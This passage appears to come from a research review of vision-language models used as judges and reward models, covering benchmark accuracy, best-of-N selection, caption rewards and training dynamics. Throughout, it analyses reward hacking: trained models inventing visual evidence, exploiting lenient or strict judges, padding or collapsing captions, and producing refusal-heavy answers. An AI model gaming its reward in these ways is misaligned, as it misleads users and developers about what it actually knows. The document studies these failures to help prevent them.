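The model first learned from example judgments, then was rewarded for using the required format and trying a tool. In the final stage, it earned the largest reward for a correct verdict with at least one successful tool call, a smaller one for a correct verdict without a successful call, and a small one for a wrong verdict after trying a tool. Ding and colleagues intend the extra reward for cases where the tool contributed to the verdict, but the formula requires only a successful call. The model could therefore earn it by cropping an image it had already read correctly.

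Ding and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.2% on benchmarks for reward models and 9.6% on tasks that require tools. The largest gains were on long documents and fine visual detail, where a closer look should help most. As with MJ1, the improvement comes from both the procedure and extensive training in judging.

*VR-Thinker* applies a similar idea to a reward model for generated images and video. Putting all the visual input in the first prompt limits how many frames fit, and information from those frames tends to get lost during a long chain of reasoning. The *VR-Thinker* model can retrieve further visual evidence while it reasons, and it keeps only a limited window of that evidence in memory.

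Other systems check the image as a separate part of the reward. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025), a verifier plans which checks to run on each answer. It is instructed to include one check against the image in almost all cases, followed by comparisons with the known answer, such as an exact match for a count or a tolerance for a measurement. In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), a model learns to crop images while it answers questions. Qwen3-VL-Max views each crop and scores it as evidence, and Qwen3-Plus supplies the reward for the final answer. Both systems give their judges the correct answer, so they suit questions with a settled answer better than open-ended ones.

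### The missing comparison

A study would need to test all the arrangements with the same judge, pairs and text to show that a description and the image together beat either alone. The table shows which arrangements the main studies tested.

| Study | Neither | Description only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as the three-step procedure |
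| Li, Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | Blank images | No | Yes | Yes |

The two studies with the best evidence for combining a description with the image never tested the description alone. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing all three conditions, but their description-only test used a much smaller sample and a different text from the one their judges wrote in the three-step procedure. So there is good evidence that a description plus the image beats the image alone, at least for the judges that Zou and colleagues tested, but we don't know whether the combination beats the description alone.

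The missing test would be easy to run. A researcher could take the anchors GPT-4o has already written, remove the image from the final comparison, and see whether accuracy stays near 75.8%. If it did, the image would matter only while the judge writes the anchor, and a text-only model could make the final comparison. If accuracy fell, that would mean the judge was using the image to catch mistakes or omissions in the anchor. Accuracy could also rise if the image mostly distracts a judge that already has the relevant facts in writing.

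## Which scores hold up when a model is trained on them

The accuracies so far come from judges scoring answers that researchers had already collected. When a developer uses a judge as a reward, its scores also affect which answers remain, because the developer either keeps the highest-scoring answer or trains the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Both methods tend to favor answers that the judge overrates.

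Suppose 1% of a model's answers invent evidence, like the inscription on the park bench, and the judge always gives these answers its top score. About 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so this fault lowers pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But when the judge picks the best of N answers, it will pick one with invented evidence whenever there is one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 8% for eight answers and 47% for 64.

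Training can go further because it changes how often the model writes such answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, as Sun and colleagues did. If β is the strength of the penalty and r(a) is the reward for answer a, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e^(r(a)/β)

If the invented answers score 2 points more than the rest and β is 0.5, their share rises from 1% to 36%. If β is 1, their share rises only to 7%, but the stronger penalty also limits real improvements.

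A judge's random mistakes do less harm in training than systematic ones, because the model can't learn to exploit them. Two judges with the same benchmark accuracy can therefore differ greatly as sources of reward, depending on how systematic their mistakes are.

### How a model could exploit each kind of judge

Describe-then-judge is weakest where the description leaves something out. A lenient judge accepts claims that the description doesn't mention, so a model earns reward by inventing details. A strict judge treats those claims as false, so the model learns to leave out true details that a typical caption would omit. Zou and colleagues saw both behaviors in judges that also had the image. These judges tended to be lenient when given a generic caption and strict when given a reference answer. The model being trained can exploit gaps in the descriptions without reading them. If captions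 rarely mention texture or distance, a lenient judge will rarely penalize claims about them.

One of Sun and colleagues' examples may show this happening. The question is where a photograph was taken, and the reference answer infers an airport in Houston from the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". After training with a reward model that received captions as well as the image, the answering model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign gave the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer. It may be the right airport, but the slogan doesn't include its name, and an ordinary caption probably wouldn't contradict the claim.

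A native judge is more vulnerable to rich but false detail. Cai and colleagues found that judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when generic filler was added. A plain justification lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, about as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, which lowered it by 12.5 points on average. Language models routinely write plain justifications, so training could easily lead a model to exploit this weakness.

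Marks drawn on an image can also mislead a native judge. On a separate set of questions, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that each answer named, whether or not the answer was right. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 57.5% when given an explanation, and 50.3% when given both an explanation and a box. In the main experiment, however, two judges rejected more wrong answers when explanations were present. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose by 2 to 6 points, depending on the kind of explanation, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 6 to 11.

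A judge that writes its own description while reading the answers can copy their mistakes into it, as the bar chart example showed. A model trained on that judge's scores could learn which phrasings get copied, and the judge would then check the answer against text copied from it. Zou and colleagues tested their anchors only on fixed sets of answers, so nobody knows how quickly a model would learn this.

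### Choosing the best of eight answers

The best evidence that benchmark accuracy carries over to selection is a test by Li and colleagues, in which six judges each picked the best of eight answers from two 7-billion-parameter models. Across the judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with the gain from selection at 0.946 for one model's answers and 0.914 for the other's. GPT-4o's choices raised the accuracy of one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on MMMU-Pro from 35.7% to 52.5%.

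Six judges are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.58 to 0.99 and 0.40 to 0.99 for the two correlations. The same judges produced both results, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The data support the claim that judges that do better on the benchmark tend to choose better, but the relationship could be anywhere from moderate to near-perfect.

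The test also suits VL-RewardBench unusually well, because some of the benchmark's pairs come from MMMU-Pro and a strong model can do well on both by solving the problems. Solving the problem helps less on an open-ended question about a photograph, where checking details matters more.

Other experiments have found a much weaker link between a judge's benchmark accuracy and how well it selects answers. The merged reward model that reached 66.0% on VL-RewardBench did worse than chance at choosing among eight answers to TextVQA questions. On MM-Vet, selecting answers with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V gave worse results than using no selection. High accuracy on one benchmark is a reason to try a judge as a selector, but a developer still needs to test it on the intended task.

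### Ranking answers and scoring them

Best-of-N selection needs only the order of the answers, while reinforcement learning often also uses the size of the scores. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on 5,717 answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge, each with a human score from 1 to 5. The judges matched the human score only 32% to 34% of the time and were off by at least two points 24% to 30% of the time.

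The judges' errors had a clear pattern. The table gives each judge's average score for answers that people rated 1, 3 or 5, calculated from the average errors.

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4-15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

All three judges score too close to the middle, mostly by rating the worst answers too high. Noisy labels would cause some of this on their own, since an answer that one annotator rated 1 may deserve a 2.

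Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues also calculated how wide a range around each judge's score must be to contain the human score 90% of the time. They used half the data to learn the typical errors and the other half to check the ranges. For LLaVA-Critic-7B, the average range was 3.05 points wide on a scale that spans only 4 points. The contrast between ranking and scoring was sharpest on ChartQA, where this judge's correlation with human scores was highest (0.51) but the range was still 3.08 points wide.

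The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence on ranking. Overall correlations were only 0.30 to 0.46, and they compare answers to different questions across a whole dataset. Selection and training require ranking several answers to the same question, but a judge could do fairly well on this measure just by recognising which questions are hard.

The poor absolute scores may also matter less than they seem to. Many recent training methods sample a group of answers to one question and convert each reward as follows:

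advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If three answers deserve 1, 3 and 5 but the judge gives them 2.7, 3.5 and 4.3, the advantages are the same, because the formula removes any uniform shift or compression. It can't remove an error that affects only some of the answers, such as extra credit for a plausible explanation.

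Absolute scores still matter if the developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, or subtracts a fixed penalty for length before calculating advantages. Whole-number scores also produce ties, and when every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. A scalar reward model avoids most ties, but its absolute scores also mean little.

The judge can instead compare answers, with the reward calculated from the results. *UniVR* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, reports that switching a vision-language judge from absolute scores to pairwise comparison made the reward more robust and improved the trained model. Comparing every pair requires more judgments than scoring each answer once, because eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparison also isn't always more accurate. In the critic training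 that Li and colleagues tested, scoring answers separately did better overall.

### Training models to write captions

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a vision-language judge failing as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images, using the group method above with three different rewards.

Two of the rewards were scores from small vision-language judges, UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen-3b (a specialised reward model) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself. For the third reward, a text-only language model read the caption and answered multiple-choice questions about the image, and the reward was the share it got right. Large vision-language models wrote the questions, and a filter kept only those that a model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. The captioner never saw the questions, so it had to write captions that would help with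 any of them.

To compare the results, a separate text-only model answered questions from 11 benchmarks using each captioner's descriptions. The table gives its accuracy as percentages.

| Captioner | ChartQA | InfoVQA | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 65.6 | 40.2 | 39.9 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward's scores | 54.9 | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores | 71.4 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
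| Trained on the question reward | 80.5 | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.3 |

With UnifiedReward as the judge, the model's captions grew shorter until it wrote only ":description". Yang, Xing and colleagues blame the judge's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. A text-only model could hardly answer 54.9% of ChartQA's questions from a caption like that, so the scores in that table row were probably measured before the final collapse.

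Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the opposite bias. It gave long captions higher scores, and the model trained on those scores learned to write long passages with only a weak basis in the image. But a native judge can improve a model even when it is a poor reward. These captions were more useful than the untrained model's by 2.6 points on average. In a similar experiment on video, a vision-language judge raised the average from 41.2% to 44.7%, while the question reward raised it to 47.5%.

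The comparison favors the question reward in two ways. The test is almost the same as the reward, since both measure whether a text-only model can answer questions from the caption. The reward's questions also came from models such as Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, so it contained information from much stronger models than the two small judges. A large native judge might have done considerably better.

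The text-only reward could also be exploited. Without a penalty for length, captions kept growing to cover more possible questions, and more than 30% hit the length limit. The researchers therefore gave full marks for length up to 2,048 tokens and reduced them to zero at 3,072. The reward also seems to improve coverage more than truthfulness. On HAT, a captioning benchmark with different metrics, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 but factuality only from 79.3 to 80.5. On the three video captioning tests, precision fell by 7 to 11 points. Some of that drop comes from true details missing from the reference captions, but Yang, Xing and colleagues accept that the longer captions also contain occasional hallucinations.

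Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, use captions to make a vision-language model safer. The model describes the image and then answers the user. A frozen text-only model, meaning one that training doesn't change, receives the caption and the question and writes its own answer. The caption earns:

caption reward = agreement × coverage

Agreement is 1 if the two answers treat the request as equally safe or unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is a judge's rating of how much the caption describes. The judge doesn't see the image, so a detailed but made-up caption could score as well as an accurate one, provided both models' answers agree on safety.

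A second reward is for the model's own answer, with usefulness and risk each scored from 0 to 5:

answer reward = usefulness × γ^risk, with γ between 0 and 1

Ma and colleagues chose multiplication over subtracting the risk because subtraction can teach a model to do nothing. If an answer scores 3 for usefulness and 4 for risk, subtraction gives −1, which is lower than the 0 for an empty refusal. With γ = 0.5, multiplication gives 0.19, so the answer scores higher than the refusal.

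After training, average scores on five safety benchmarks rose by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four models, with little or no loss of general visual ability. For two of the models, part of the gain may be a recovery, because asking for a caption first had lowered their safety averages by 9.2 and 6.6 points before training. The 19.0-point gain came from a different model, which captioning first had not harmed.

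Both studies reward captions, so they are only indirect evidence about judging answers. A caption is meant to serve many purposes, so a researcher can test it by giving it to another model and asking that model questions. This test doesn't suit an answer such as the name of a park, which doesn't have those other uses, and someone still has to check whether the answer is true. However, a native judge's bias toward short or long text can dominate a training run for answers as well as captions.

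### Training models to answer questions

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then rated the answers independently. One reward scored only the form of the output and favored refusals. As a 2-billion-parameter model earned more of this reward, its independent rating fell by almost one point on a ten-point scale, and the evaluator classed 42.6% of its answers as reward hacking. The share was 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model, but more than half of that model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

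A reward that matched keywords from a reference answer cut the smaller model's rate to 25.5%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7% overall, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous requests. A model can pass such a check by mentioning plausible objects, whether or not they are in the image. When Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge on chart questions, hacking went down. But the task was different, and the judge was the same model they used as the independent evaluator elsewhere, so this isn't a clean comparison of text with direct viewing.

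As a warning sign, the study also measures the rate of hacking among only the answers whose reward rose during training. If this rate is higher than the overall rate, the reward gains come disproportionately from hacking.

Higher accuracy after training also doesn't prove that a reward taught the model to look at images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 100 steps. On new problems shown with their diagrams, accuracy rose by 23.8 points after training with diagrams and by 13.7 points after training without images, so more than half of the gain didn't require learning from images. The experiment changed what the model saw during training, not what the judge saw.

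Text-only rewards have worked for training on answers. *VisionThink* checked 1,000 verdicts from its text-only judge, which marks each answer right or wrong, and found no mistakes. That judge is given the correct answer, though, so its task is much easier than judging from a description. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) comes closer to describe-then-judge. It uses detailed captions in place of videos, reports that the resulting scores align well with GPT-4V's, and finds that training on those scores improves answers to questions about video.

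No published training run seems to compare a reward based on written descriptions with one based on the image itself on the same answering task. Sun and colleagues came closest, but one of their reward models received the image with human-written text about it and the other received only the image, so neither received the text alone.
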